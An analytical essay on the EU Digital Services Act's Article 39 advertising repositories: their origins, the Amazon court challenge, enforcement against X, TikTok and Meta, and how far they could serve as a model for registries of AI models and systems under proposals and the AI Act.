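# The EU's Article 39 advertising repositories as a precedent for AI registries

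## What Article 39 requires and where it came from

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) is the EU's general law on online intermediaries. Article 39 requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, called an advertising repository. Anyone designing a public registry of AI models, incidents or outputs has to decide who must file, what each entry contains and who may read it. Article 39 answers these questions for online advertising, and its answers have already been challenged in court, though few authors have proposed copying it for AI registries.

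### The problem and the first ad libraries

Anyone can see a newspaper advertisement or a television commercial, so rivals, reporters and regulators can check it. A targeted online advertisement appears only to the people the advertiser wants to reach. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a structural information gap, in which the platform and the advertiser know what ran but the people who might hold them to account do not. A politician can promise one thing to one group of voters and the opposite to another, with little risk that either group finds out. Researchers can collect only some of these advertisements with automated tools or through volunteers, and platforms can obstruct both methods.

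The gap became a political issue after the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Facebook gave parliamentary investigators in both countries selected advertising data, but only well over a year later. In October 2017 US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to keep a public record of political advertisements. Within days Facebook announced an ad library, which opened in May 2018. Google and Twitter followed the same year. Leerssen and colleagues interpret these voluntary libraries, which mostly covered political advertising, as an attempt to prevent binding rules. When Canada required public registers of political advertisements in December 2018, Google responded by no longer selling such advertisements there.

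Leerssen and colleagues still thought the libraries could be very useful. A disclaimer informs only the user who sees the advertisement, whereas journalists, campaigners, authorities and competing advertisers can all search a public library. They could report an unlawful advertisement to a regulator, sue over it, or use the platform's own complaint procedure, which costs little. Where no law applied, they could publicise what they found. Advertisers might also behave better because they knew somebody could be looking. These benefits depended on people with the skill and motive to search, and Leerssen and colleagues did not assume there would be any.

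The libraries of 2018 and 2019 were inadequate. Facebook employed some 3,000 to 4,000 people to review political advertisements, yet its system could label advertisements for commercial products as political if the text contained "bush" or "clinton", and it missed advertisements about gun rights and civil rights. Identity checks were also weak. Vice Magazine got Facebook's authorisation to run advertisements in the names of sitting US senators, and the newsroom ProPublica traced 12 campaigns by non-existent non-profits to industry trade organisations. Google disclosed the age, gender and location that the buyer had targeted, plus five keywords, while Facebook disclosed who had seen the advertisement but not whom the buyer had targeted. Facebook's API, which let programs query the data, had so many bugs that it was almost unusable.

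Leerssen and colleagues proposed three remedies: publishing every advertisement, political or not; verifying buyers; and disclosing all the targeting methods a buyer had selected. Article 39, adopted three years later, fully matches the first and partly matches the other two.

### The text, clause by clause

Article 39 is short, with one paragraph on the archive, one on its fields and one on removed advertisements, according to *Art. 39 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the official wording.

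**Who must comply.** Article 39 applies to very large platforms and search engines that show advertisements on their own interfaces. A service is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission has formally designated it. Smaller services have no repository duty, however many advertisements they carry. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the Commission's list, which includes services from Meta, Google, TikTok, Temu and Zalando and, since August 2026, Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. The scope of the duty is not quite settled. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) argues that ad networks, which connect advertisers with the publishers of websites and apps, also count as platforms, and that some may be very large ones. A company that breaches the DSA's duties for very large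 services risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 39 requires that people can search the archive by several criteria at once, such as brand and date, and that programs can query it through an API. The tool must be "searchable and reliable", but the article sets no figures for speed, query limits or download size. The Commission may, but does not have to, issue guidelines on the structure and functions of repositories after consulting researchers and the public.

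Providers must keep each entry in the repository while the advertisement runs and for one year after it was last shown. They may then delete it, so a study of how advertising changes over several years depends on copies that researchers saved before deletion.

The repository may not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisement or could have seen it, but it must name the advertiser.

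Article 39 requires providers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the information is accurate and complete. It states no acceptable error rate and does not explicitly require providers to verify who the advertiser is.

The fields are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that an invented company, Dozewell, sells a herbal sleep drink, and that a media agency buys a video advertisement for it on a very large platform. The entry would look like this:

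| Field in Article 39(2) | Entry for the invented advertisement |
| --- | --- |
| Content, including the product or brand and the subject matter | The video itself; "Dozewell"; a herbal sleep drink |
| Person on whose behalf it runs | Dozewell Ltd |
| Person who paid, if different | The media agency, by name |
| Period | 3 March to 30 April 2026 |
| Whether it targeted particular groups, with the main parameters, including those used to exclude people | Yes: women aged 25 to 44 in Germany and Austria with an interest in fitness; existing customers excluded |
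| People reached, in total and, for targeted groups, by Member State | 412,000: 350,000 in Germany and 62,000 in Austria |

The entry would have to stay online until 30 April 2027.

The table omits one field, which covers commercial posts that the platform was not paid to show. If Dozewell also pays a fitness influencer to praise the drink in an ordinary post, the platform has sold no advertisement. Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial, and the repository must include the posts declared this way. Leerssen and colleagues had pointed out that the voluntary libraries missed paid content outside the advertising system. Article 39 fills this gap only when influencers declare their paid posts.

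The list also has no field for the price, although the voluntary libraries did publish spending on political advertisements. It requires only the "main" targeting parameters, and the provider decides which ones are main. It also covers the audience the advertiser meant to reach in more detail than the audience the platform's software selected. Recital 95, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the DSA's articles, calls for information on both targeting and delivery, as the EU's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), discussed below, notes. For delivery, however, the binding list requires only counts of the people reached. If the platform's software had shown the Dozewell video almost entirely to the youngest women in the target group, the entry would not reveal it.

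### Advertisements that the platform has removed

When a provider takes an advertisement down for alleged illegality or a breach of its own terms, Article 39(3) requires the repository to omit the advertisement's content and the identities of the person on whose behalf it ran and the person who paid for it. The entry must instead give the reasons for the removal, taken from the statement that Article 17 of the DSA requires the provider to send to users whose content it restricts. These include what the provider did, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and which law or contractual term it applied. If an authority ordered the removal, the entry gives the legal basis of the order.

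Suppose the platform decides on 10 April that the Dozewell video makes an unlawful health claim. The entry still shows that an advertisement ran from 3 March and targeted women aged 25 to 44 in two countries, along with how many people it reached and why the platform removed it. It no longer includes the video, the name Dozewell or the name of the agency. A researcher therefore cannot check whether the claim was unlawful, whether the same company placed forty similar advertisements, or whether it came back under the same name a week later. Only someone who had copied the entry before 10 April could check these things.

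The removal rule works against the repositories' stated purpose, which Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 95* gives as helping supervision and research into risks such as illegal advertisements, manipulative techniques and disinformation. Under the rule, the public record has the least information about the advertisements that watchdogs have most reason to study. The rule is plausible because a repository that kept illegal advertisements on display would go on publishing them, and because the word "alleged" means that an advertiser may have done nothing wrong. But the first reason hardly applies to the names, and the platform's own allegation is enough to hide them.

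### Public repository and researcher access

Researchers can also get platform data through Article 40 of the DSA. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain non-public data, but only through the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, and only for research on systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. The platform may ask the regulator to amend the request if disclosure would endanger trade secrets. Article 40(12) gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible.

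Article 39 has none of these conditions. Anyone can search a repository without giving a reason, but the law fixes in advance the short list of facts they will find. Article 40 can give a few people with an approved purpose access to much more, including confidential material. In principle, a vetted researcher could use it to request the information that Article 39(3) withholds about removed advertisements, but a consumer group that only wants to know who is selling a dubious sleep drink could not.

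### Amazon's challenge

A central issue in the main lawsuit over Article 39 was whether the public needed access to advertising repositories at all. The Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large platform in April 2023. Amazon did not dispute that it had more than 45 million users. It asked the EU General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the designation or, failing that, to free it from the duties to maintain a repository and to offer recommendations not based on profiling.

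In September 2023 the General Court suspended Amazon's repository duty until judgment, but not its duty on recommendations, as Agence Europe reported. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the higher court, lifted the suspension. According to the ruling, quoted in Ecommerce News' *Amazon needs to comply with EU ad database*, a suspension could delay the DSA's aims for several years and let an online environment that threatened fundamental rights persist. The Vice-President found that the EU's interest in avoiding this outweighed Amazon's commercial interest.

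The EU General Court rejected all of Amazon's arguments in its full judgment on 19 November 2025. Amazon had argued, among other things, that lawmakers could have opened the repository only to researchers and authorities. The court answered that consumers benefit from information about the advertisements aimed at them, and that the media and consumer associations can watch for illegal products or for unsuitable ones promoted to minors. It held that limiting access to researchers and authorities would make those aims harder to achieve.

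Amazon argued that competitors could use the repository to copy an advertiser's strategy and that advertisers would move to platforms without one. The court accepted that Article 39 interferes with the protection of confidential business information, which falls under the right to private life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But it found the interference proportionate, partly because everyone can already see an advertisement's content and advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue by its own account. Amazon's economic study had called information about an advertisement's success "crucial", and the court replied that Article 39 does not require sales figures. That reply is slightly incomplete, since the repository does disclose reach, which many advertisers would count as a kind of success. But the study had not defined the term, and it relied on research from 1953.

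Grisse (2025), in *Advertising Repositories (Article 39 DSA)*, also addresses the trade-secret question by comparing Article 39 with the disclosures that Articles 26 and 27 of the DSA already require. Once those disclosures have made a targeting parameter public, publishing it under Article 39 cannot reveal a trade secret.

Amazon also argued that it was treated unequally, because marketplaces do not create the risks that social networks do, and because smaller marketplaces and ordinary online retailers do not have the same duties. The judges pointed out that Amazon's own advertising terms prohibit deceptive, political and discriminatory advertisements, and that Amazon did not deny that users could misuse advertisements or comments in such ways. A marketplace with 45 million users can expose far more people to illegal content than a small one. Unlike a retailer, which publishes its own information,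 a platform carries other people's and has exemptions from liability for it. Amazon complained of complex changes to its computer systems but did not estimate their cost. The court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs.

The judgment strongly supports public repositories, but that support is limited in two ways. First, on the freedom to conduct a business and on equal treatment, the court asked only whether lawmakers had made an arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate choice, a test that few laws fail. Second, the court applied a stricter test on confidentiality, but Amazon lost on that point partly for lack of evidence and partly because the repository omits what the company had described as most sensitive. This reasoning would give less support to a public register that required a company's most closely guarded information.

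Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice. The CJEU's *DSA* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, notes that an appeal can concern only points of law. The Commission has also appealed, despite having won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that the judges should not have let Amazon contest certain provisions of the DSA in this way. Peers, in an update of 18 October 2026, lists both appeals and no ruling on either. Amazon must comply with the repository duty until the Court of Justice decides.

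## How well the repositories have worked

The General Court upheld public repositories partly because consumers, journalists and campaigners could use them to spot illegal advertising. For that to work, people must be able to find an advertisement in the repository, its entry must be true and complete, and somebody must be able to use it to achieve something. The repositories have mostly done badly on the first two requirements. They have still been useful, although Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows how a company can distort what people see in even a good archive.

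### Finding an advertisement

In April 2024 the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst published an early comparison of the ad archives of 11 large technology companies, based on twelve tests. *The One Simple Trick to Measuring Abuse in Tech’s $440 Billion Ads* (Leathern, 2024) quotes their conclusion that none of the tools worked as well as watchdogs needed.

The Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT) has since run a more detailed test of four platforms. For ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), researchers rated the repositories of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat on 13 criteria drawn from Article 39, covering both the search functions and the information in each entry. They also noted advertisements in the platforms' feeds and then looked for the same ones in the repositories. This comparison is the most telling part of the test, because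 someone who only browses a repository will never notice what is missing. All four platforms had a public repository with an API, but none fully complied with the law. As of April 2026, the main differences were:

| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ways to search | Keyword or advertiser | Keyword or advertiser | Advertiser's name or web address | Advertiser's exact username |
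| Reliability of search | Fairly good, but some entries later disappear | Obvious search terms often fail | Good for a known advertiser | Most advertisements from the feed were missing |
| Content | Complete | Video only, without description, hashtags or link | Complete | Complete apart from some links |
| Targeting | Age, gender and location | Age, gender, country and sometimes interests | Broad categories only | Age and gender |
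| Reach | Exact | Broad bands | Broad bands, one country at a time | Exact |

How easily users can find an ad depends on the repository's search functions. A consumer group worried about herbal sleep drinks could search Meta's repository for "sleep" and might find Dozewell, the invented company from the earlier example. In Google's repository, the group would need to know Dozewell's name or web address, and in Snapchat's, its exact username.

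ÖIAT does not report how many advertisements it looked for, so its test ranks the platforms but gives no coverage rate. The results can also become outdated quickly. Snapchat's repository was barely usable in March 2026, but an update in April improved it significantly.

### The case against X

The best evidence on coverage comes from the European Commission's decision of 5 December 2025 against X, formerly Twitter. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did in January 2026. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that outside researchers could in principle have reached the same results without confidential company data, which weakens the case for keeping such decisions secret.

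To search X's repository, users had to choose one advertiser, one Member State and one period. They could not search by an advertisement's text, who paid for it or whom it targeted. The tool produced a spreadsheet instead of showing the results on the page. Users could look up campaigns they already knew about but had little chance of discovering others.

Each search also took at least three minutes and twenty seconds. The user's browser checked every two seconds whether the file was ready, and X's system released it only after 100 checks. The wait was the same for an empty file as for one with hundreds of advertisements. Looking up a single advertiser in all 27 Member States, one search after another, would take 90 minutes. When the Commission's technicians sent the 100 checks faster, they got their files in 15 seconds. At that speed, the 27 searches would take under seven minutes.

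X blamed its technical architecture for the delay and warned that a faster system would be costly and might introduce errors. The European Commission found no errors in the files it had obtained quickly and concluded that the delay was intentional. X's explanation is hard to believe, since a real technical limit would normally slow large files more than empty ones.

X's API did not work either. It returned an error message in repeated trials, even to users who paid $100 a month for access. X said that access was free and that it had fixed a bug on 13 July 2024, but the API failed again when the Commission tested it in February 2025. X also cited a favourable independent audit of its repository, but the auditors had been unable to use the API themselves.

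A researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris measured the coverage of X's repository, starting with 31,362 advertisements that 151 X users in France saw between September 2023 and April 2024. In a random sample of 250, only 58% appeared in the repository. The researcher also checked 12,175 advertisements from 20 of the largest advertisers in France, and 47% appeared. One of these advertisers was missing from the repository altogether. Excluding it, 5,768 of 11,045 advertisements appeared, or 52%.

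X objected that the study was small, covered only France and came soon after the DSA took effect. The sample size is not a serious problem, because 250 random advertisements give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of 42 points. X's objection is stronger on coverage, since the study drew on only 151 users in one country. But the Commission found a similar problem in Germany, where a search for one large advertiser returned over 260 advertisements on 7 May 2024 and none five weeks later, although some were less than a year old.

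Mozilla and CheckFirst had found fewer gaps at X, but they had looked for only ten advertisements, all from one user's feed, the day after that user saw them. The European Commission suggests the timing may explain the difference, because older advertisements were more likely to be missing. If so, a completeness check should look for the same advertisements again weeks or months later.

Low coverage makes it hard to estimate how many scam advertisements ran, because scams are probably missing more often than other advertisements. The French study attributed the gaps largely to suspended and deleted accounts, and scammers are much more likely than other advertisers to lose their accounts. If an investigator finds 50 scam advertisements in a repository with 58% coverage, dividing 50 by 0.58 suggests that about 86 ran. But if the repository still held only a fifth of the scams, the actual number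 would be 250. The rule on removed advertisements does not permit such gaps, because it lets a platform delete some details from an entry but requires it to keep the entry.

### Whether the entries are true and complete

An advertisement that appears in a search may still have an inaccurate entry. On all four platforms in ÖIAT's test, advertisers enter the names of the payer and the beneficiary themselves. Meta and Google offer to check identity documents, but many advertisers run advertisements without this check. If Dozewell's agency typed "Sleep Health Institute" into both fields, the entry would look complete but be false.

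TikTok and Google give reach only in bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 people, so an advertisement that reached 1,100 people would look the same as one that reached 9,900. ÖIAT counts this as compliance, which seems generous given that Article 39 requires the total number.

X's entries contained only a link to the original post, not the advertisement itself. If the advertiser deleted or edited the post, the evidence disappeared or changed, and X's terms of service prohibited users from scraping a copy. X argued that storing the content would take disproportionate resources and that advertisers had a right to delete their posts. The European Commission replied that X already stored the advertisements in order to show them, and that the law requires entries to stay up for a year so that dishonest advertisers cannot escape scrutiny by deleting the evidence. X also withheld some payers' names on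 privacy grounds, and the Commission answered that Article 39 gives platforms the legal basis to publish them.

The repositories are weakest on paid posts by influencers. Google has no section for them. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat do, but ÖIAT found these sections practically unusable because creators seldom label their paid posts properly. X published a 13-gigabyte file with at least 161 million entries, too large for ordinary software to open. Each entry appeared at least 57 times, so the file probably contained no more than about 2.8 million distinct entries.

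X argued in its defence that it had made "reasonable efforts", the phrase Article 39 uses. The European Commission reads the phrase as covering only the collection of accurate and complete information from advertisers, so a platform cannot use it to excuse a search tool that fails. It is still unclear whether a platform that lets advertisers type in any name they like has made a reasonable effort.

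### What people have done with the archives

Despite these faults, people do use the archives, mainly Meta's. In *News from the ad archive*, Leerssen and other colleagues studied how journalists used Facebook's library. Reporters had used it to cover political campaigns generally and to expose disinformation, hate speech and campaigns that posed as grassroots movements. The journalists interviewed for the study were critical of the library's usability and reliability.

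Researchers have also had successes with the repositories. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, the research group AI Forensics analysed disinformation campaigns, probably of Russian origin, in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission says nobody could have done this study with X's repository, because the researchers would have needed to know the advertisers in advance.

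Some of the strongest evidence that public search matters comes from internal Meta documents, which Reuters described in an investigation that Carrier Management republished. In one document from 2024, staff complained that regulators would open Meta's ad library and show them several similar scam advertisements. Regulators could find scams easily by searching for phrases such as "free gift" and "guaranteed profit". Managers proposed abolishing the keyword search, but Meta kept it because it feared how regulators would react. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta was not considering removing it.

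In 2024 Meta feared that the Japanese government would make it verify every advertiser, and it knew that officials were judging its performance by searching its ad library. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. By the end of the campaign, the searches had turned up no scams for four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" that it has used in other markets, including Europe.

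Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called it disingenuous to suggest this was misleading. He said Meta had deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had halved in the past year.

Stone is right that the deletions removed real scams, so the officials' searches did some good. But the deletions also made the searches useless as a measure of how many scams were running. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the officials' keywords would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the officials see scams fall by 100% when the true number has fallen by 5%. Article 39 would not prevent this in the EU, because the entry for a removed advertisement no longer contains the scam's wording, so a search for that wording would not find it.

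### Enforcement

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving its advertising repository and, according to the German regulator, misleading design and researchers' access to data (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the repository's search, response times, published information and API. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account.

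X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an audit. That deadline is more than three years after the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023. By then, the one-year retention period will have expired for most of the advertisements that were missing during the case, so X will never have to add them.

In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that people could not search TikTok's repository comprehensively, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*. The Commission later accepted binding commitments from TikTok instead of fining it, on the same day that it fined X. TikTok promised to show the full advertisement, including its links, to update the repository within 24 hours, to add search filters, and to publish targeting criteria and the age, gender and country of the people reached, according to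 Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026) reports that the commitments bind TikTok for five years.

TikTok was to make the changes in stages, over two to twelve months. When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, four months after the Commission accepted the commitments, TikTok had made none of the changes. If the periods began at acceptance, TikTok had already missed the earliest deadline, and the last one falls in December 2026. A senior EU official said in Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository* that the main goal was to get platforms to comply, not to fine them at all costs.

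In the newest case, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), reports that millions of these advertisements produced billions of views in the EU. The findings do not concern Article 39, but they show the limits of transparency, since Meta's repository came closest to compliance in ÖIAT's test and the scams ran anyway. The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published in October, similarly concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer how well large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

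### Proposed remedies

ÖIAT wants the Commission to require identity checks for advertisers and keyword search across the full text of advertisements. It also asks for enforcement on influencers' paid posts, regular independent checks of coverage and investigations of more platforms.

In Meta's own tests, which a Reuters story in Carrier Management describes, verifying advertisers' identities cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in markets that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government reported a fall of 96% for investment scams, but it had also introduced fines, its own scanning system and a complaints portal. Meta's staff found that many of the blocked advertisements ran in other countries instead. The company estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. An EU-wide rule would probably help people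 in the EU, partly by shifting scams to people elsewhere.

Leathern, who led the Facebook team that launched its ad library, makes a simpler proposal, which is for platforms to give researchers and non-profits a daily random sample of their advertisements in each country. He argues that ad libraries help people find particular advertisements, but nobody knows the total against which to count the bad ones. Researchers could use a random sample to estimate the share that are bad. If 1% of advertisements are scams, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100, and the estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Researchers could then compare platforms with each other and over time, which they can't do with keyword searches.

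Leathern's proposal is weak because the platform would supply the sample. If the platform drew it from a repository that it had already cleaned, the result would be as misleading as the Japanese searches. It would have to draw from all the advertisements it had shown, including those it later removed. The proposal also counts every advertisement equally, whereas a sample weighted by views would better measure how many scams people see. ÖIAT's coverage checks are harder to manipulate because they start from users' feeds, but they need enough volunteers to be representative. The two methods would work best together, with the feeds used to check the platform's sample.

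The Commission may soon take up some of these ideas. From 4 November to 2 December 2026, it collected evidence for guidelines on repositories (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation*, 2026). By then, the DSA had applied to X for more than three years. X complained in its defence that the Commission had given no guidance on terms such as "searchable", and the Commission answered that Article 39 applies without guidelines. That answer is legally convincing, but the Commission could still use guidelines to set figures that Article 39 lacks, such as a maximum response time and a minimum coverage rate, and to decide who measures them.

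## Registries of AI models and systems

Advertising repositories have helped outsiders find harm, despite the gaps that companies have left in them. When Article 39 was still a draft, DSA Observatory's *Platform ad archives in Article 30 DSA* (2021) called the archive a "registry" that would put advertisements only their targets had seen on the public record. Somebody who wanted the same for AI could argue as follows:

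1. Only platforms and advertisers can see all the targeted advertisements that run.
2. A public record with one entry for each advertisement lets outsiders find the harmful ones.
3. AI developers have the same kind of private knowledge about their models and systems.
4. AI therefore needs a public record of the same kind.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though supporters of AI registries make parts of it.

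### Objections to the argument

The claim about platforms is broadly right, because a few users can't show what millions of others see. But outsiders can see more advertising than it implies. The French study of X, for example, started from what users had seen.

The claim that outsiders will find the harmful items is harder to defend. Scams are probably the advertisements most often missing from repositories, and Meta deleted the ones that Japanese officials were likely to find. An AI registry could have the same problem if careful developers filed full entries and reckless ones filed nothing. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) regard this as an advantage because a registry would separate developers who follow the rules from those who may need closer scrutiny. A registry can do this only if the government has another way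 to learn about unregistered models.

The comparison between platforms and AI developers is the weakest step. A platform knows exactly which advertisement it showed, while a developer knows how it trained a model but not everything the model can do, as Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't file what it doesn't know. Also, anyone can test a public chatbot, whereas people outside an advertisement's target group never see the advertisement. But outsiders can't see how the developer trained the model, which safety tests it ran or what it is building next.

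Even if AI developers had the same kind of knowledge, they could share it with a government instead of the public. Publishing an advertisement reveals little because thousands of people have already seen it, which is one reason Amazon's trade-secret argument failed. But few people outside a developer have seen a model's design or the results of its weapons-related tests. A confidential filing would end the developer's monopoly on that knowledge with less risk than publication.

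### Borrowing from platform law

Some authors want AI law to borrow from platform law more generally. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) argues that social media and generative AI both moderate content, learn users' preferences and use opaque algorithms. Appel considers most of the differences matters of degree, and lists researcher access, independent oversight and mandatory audits as viable options for AI. Appel also cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), who suggest extending and adapting the DSA's rules to generative AI.

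According to Appel, social media companies usually remove content after it has appeared, whereas chatbots mostly moderate before the user sees anything, often without the user noticing. A public record can therefore list the content a social media company removed and explain the removal, but a record of published items would miss most chatbot moderation.

The two kinds of service are also merging, as Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) observe in a draft paper on systemic risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that are, or form part of, very large platforms or search engines. ChatGPT now has that status under the DSA. Article 39 therefore applies to any advertisements it shows in the EU, but its repository would contain no information about the model that generates its answers.

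No published proposal for an AI registry seems to name advertising repositories as its model. The closest is probably *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), which borrows a different tool from the same industry, the transparency reports that social media companies publish. Those reports give totals, such as how many posts a company removed and how many government requests it received. The paper proposes that developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie many AI products, regularly publish similar reports. These would draw on the 100 indicators of a 2023 index, on which ten major developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. Because the indicators would be the same for everyone, developers couldn't report only what made them look good.

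Totals can reveal things that individual entries can't. X's first report under the DSA listed over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Polish and several other languages. But readers have to trust such figures, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to validate them. A researcher using an advertising repository can compare a single entry with the advertisement.

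### Registries that only governments can read

Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to register large generative models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be illegal for developers or customers to use an unregistered model. The proposal deliberately departed from a draft of the AI Act that would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect commercial details to encourage innovation, though they left room for sharing other information with the public.

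Their reasoning only partly supports a confidential registry. They object that it is not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have this knowledge, and also that the public lacks it. A confidential registry informs officials but not the public, who have to trust officials to act on what they read.

Hadfield also co-wrote the most detailed proposal, so the two do not amount to independent support. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national registries in which developers would have to enter a model before releasing it to the public. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

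- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, the word fragments that language models process;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters, the numerical values set in training, while it runs;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations and it specialises in, or demonstrably makes it easier to work in, a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

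McKernon and colleagues set their computing power thresholds high enough to exclude every model released before 2024, and expected governments to keep revising them. Article 39 selects services by their number of users, which suits advertising because a deceptive advertisement does more harm the more people see it. That criterion suits AI models less well, because a model could do serious harm by helping a single user build a weapon. Computing power also has the advantage that developers know it before release.

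Each entry would cover the developer, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used in training, the hardware, security, test results, intended functions and monitoring after release. It would also state whether the developer had published any of the model's components. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

An advertisement usually stays the same while it runs, but a model can have dozens of versions. GPT-3 began as eight models and had at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would let developers register a family of models and file a full new entry only when a version was, for example, 20% larger than the family's previous largest model. If that model had 1 trillion parameters, a version with 1.1 trillion would only need to be listed by name, while one with 1.3 trillion would need a full entry. This would save a lot of paperwork,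 but further training can make a model more dangerous without making it larger. The proposed safeguard was a similar threshold for dangerous capabilities, which depended on tests that McKernon and colleagues thought unreliable at the time.

The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. McKernon and colleagues worry that a public registry would help criminals as well as competitors. Test results could show people how to misuse a model, the locations of data centres could attract saboteurs, and details of training could intensify the race between developers. They add that governments could set up a private registry faster because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies, which is a good reason to start with a private registry but a poor reason to keep it private.

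The lookup would be mainly for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that the models they used were on the register, and both they and developers could be fined. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry would not be a licensing scheme. The 2023 proposal comes closer to one, because it would remove models from the register for deceptive filings, which would make them illegal to use.

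China already requires providers to file certain algorithms with the government. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, the requirement covers algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. A registry can therefore serve censorship as well as safety, and it is harder for the public to tell how a registry is being used if it is confidential.

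### The AI Act's public database

The EU's public database covers AI systems with particular uses, not the models underlying them. The Commission sets it up and maintains it with the Member States, according to the text of the AI Act quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 71*. It includes systems in the high-risk fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models must separately publish a summary of their training content, a duty the AI Office has enforced since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

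Providers register their own systems, and public authorities also register the systems they use. The legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 71)* requires the entries to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The main exception is a non-public section for sensitive uses in law enforcement, migration and border control. Recital 131, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives keyword search as an example of a user-friendly feature.

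Providers must also register in the database systems that work in a high-risk field but that they consider harmless. The Commission tried to drop this duty but failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU's July amendments kept the duty because registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also deleted the fields for the summary of why the provider considers the system harmless and the list of Member States where it is available.

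The public can still see which exemption a provider has claimed, but the first deletion removes the reasoning that would help a journalist spot a bad claim. National authorities can still request the provider's full assessment, but they are more likely to do so if they have a reason for suspicion, which the published summary might have given them.

It is too early to judge the database by its results. The rules that define high-risk systems in these fields apply only from 2 December 2027, so providers have little reason to register before then.

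The main designs compare with Article 39 as follows:

| | Article 39 | McKernon and colleagues' registry | AI Act database | Transparency reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One entry covers | One advertisement | A model or family of models | One AI system | A developer's models over a period |
| Who keeps it | Each platform | A national government | The Commission | Each developer |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is registered | Anyone, apart from the non-public sections | Anyone |
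| How often it changes | As advertisements start and stop | Twice a year, and for major new versions | When the provider's information changes | At regular intervals |
| How outsiders can check it | Compare entries with advertisements that users saw | They can't check the contents | Test the system, if they can get access | Rarely possible |

### Fitting an AI system into the advertising fields

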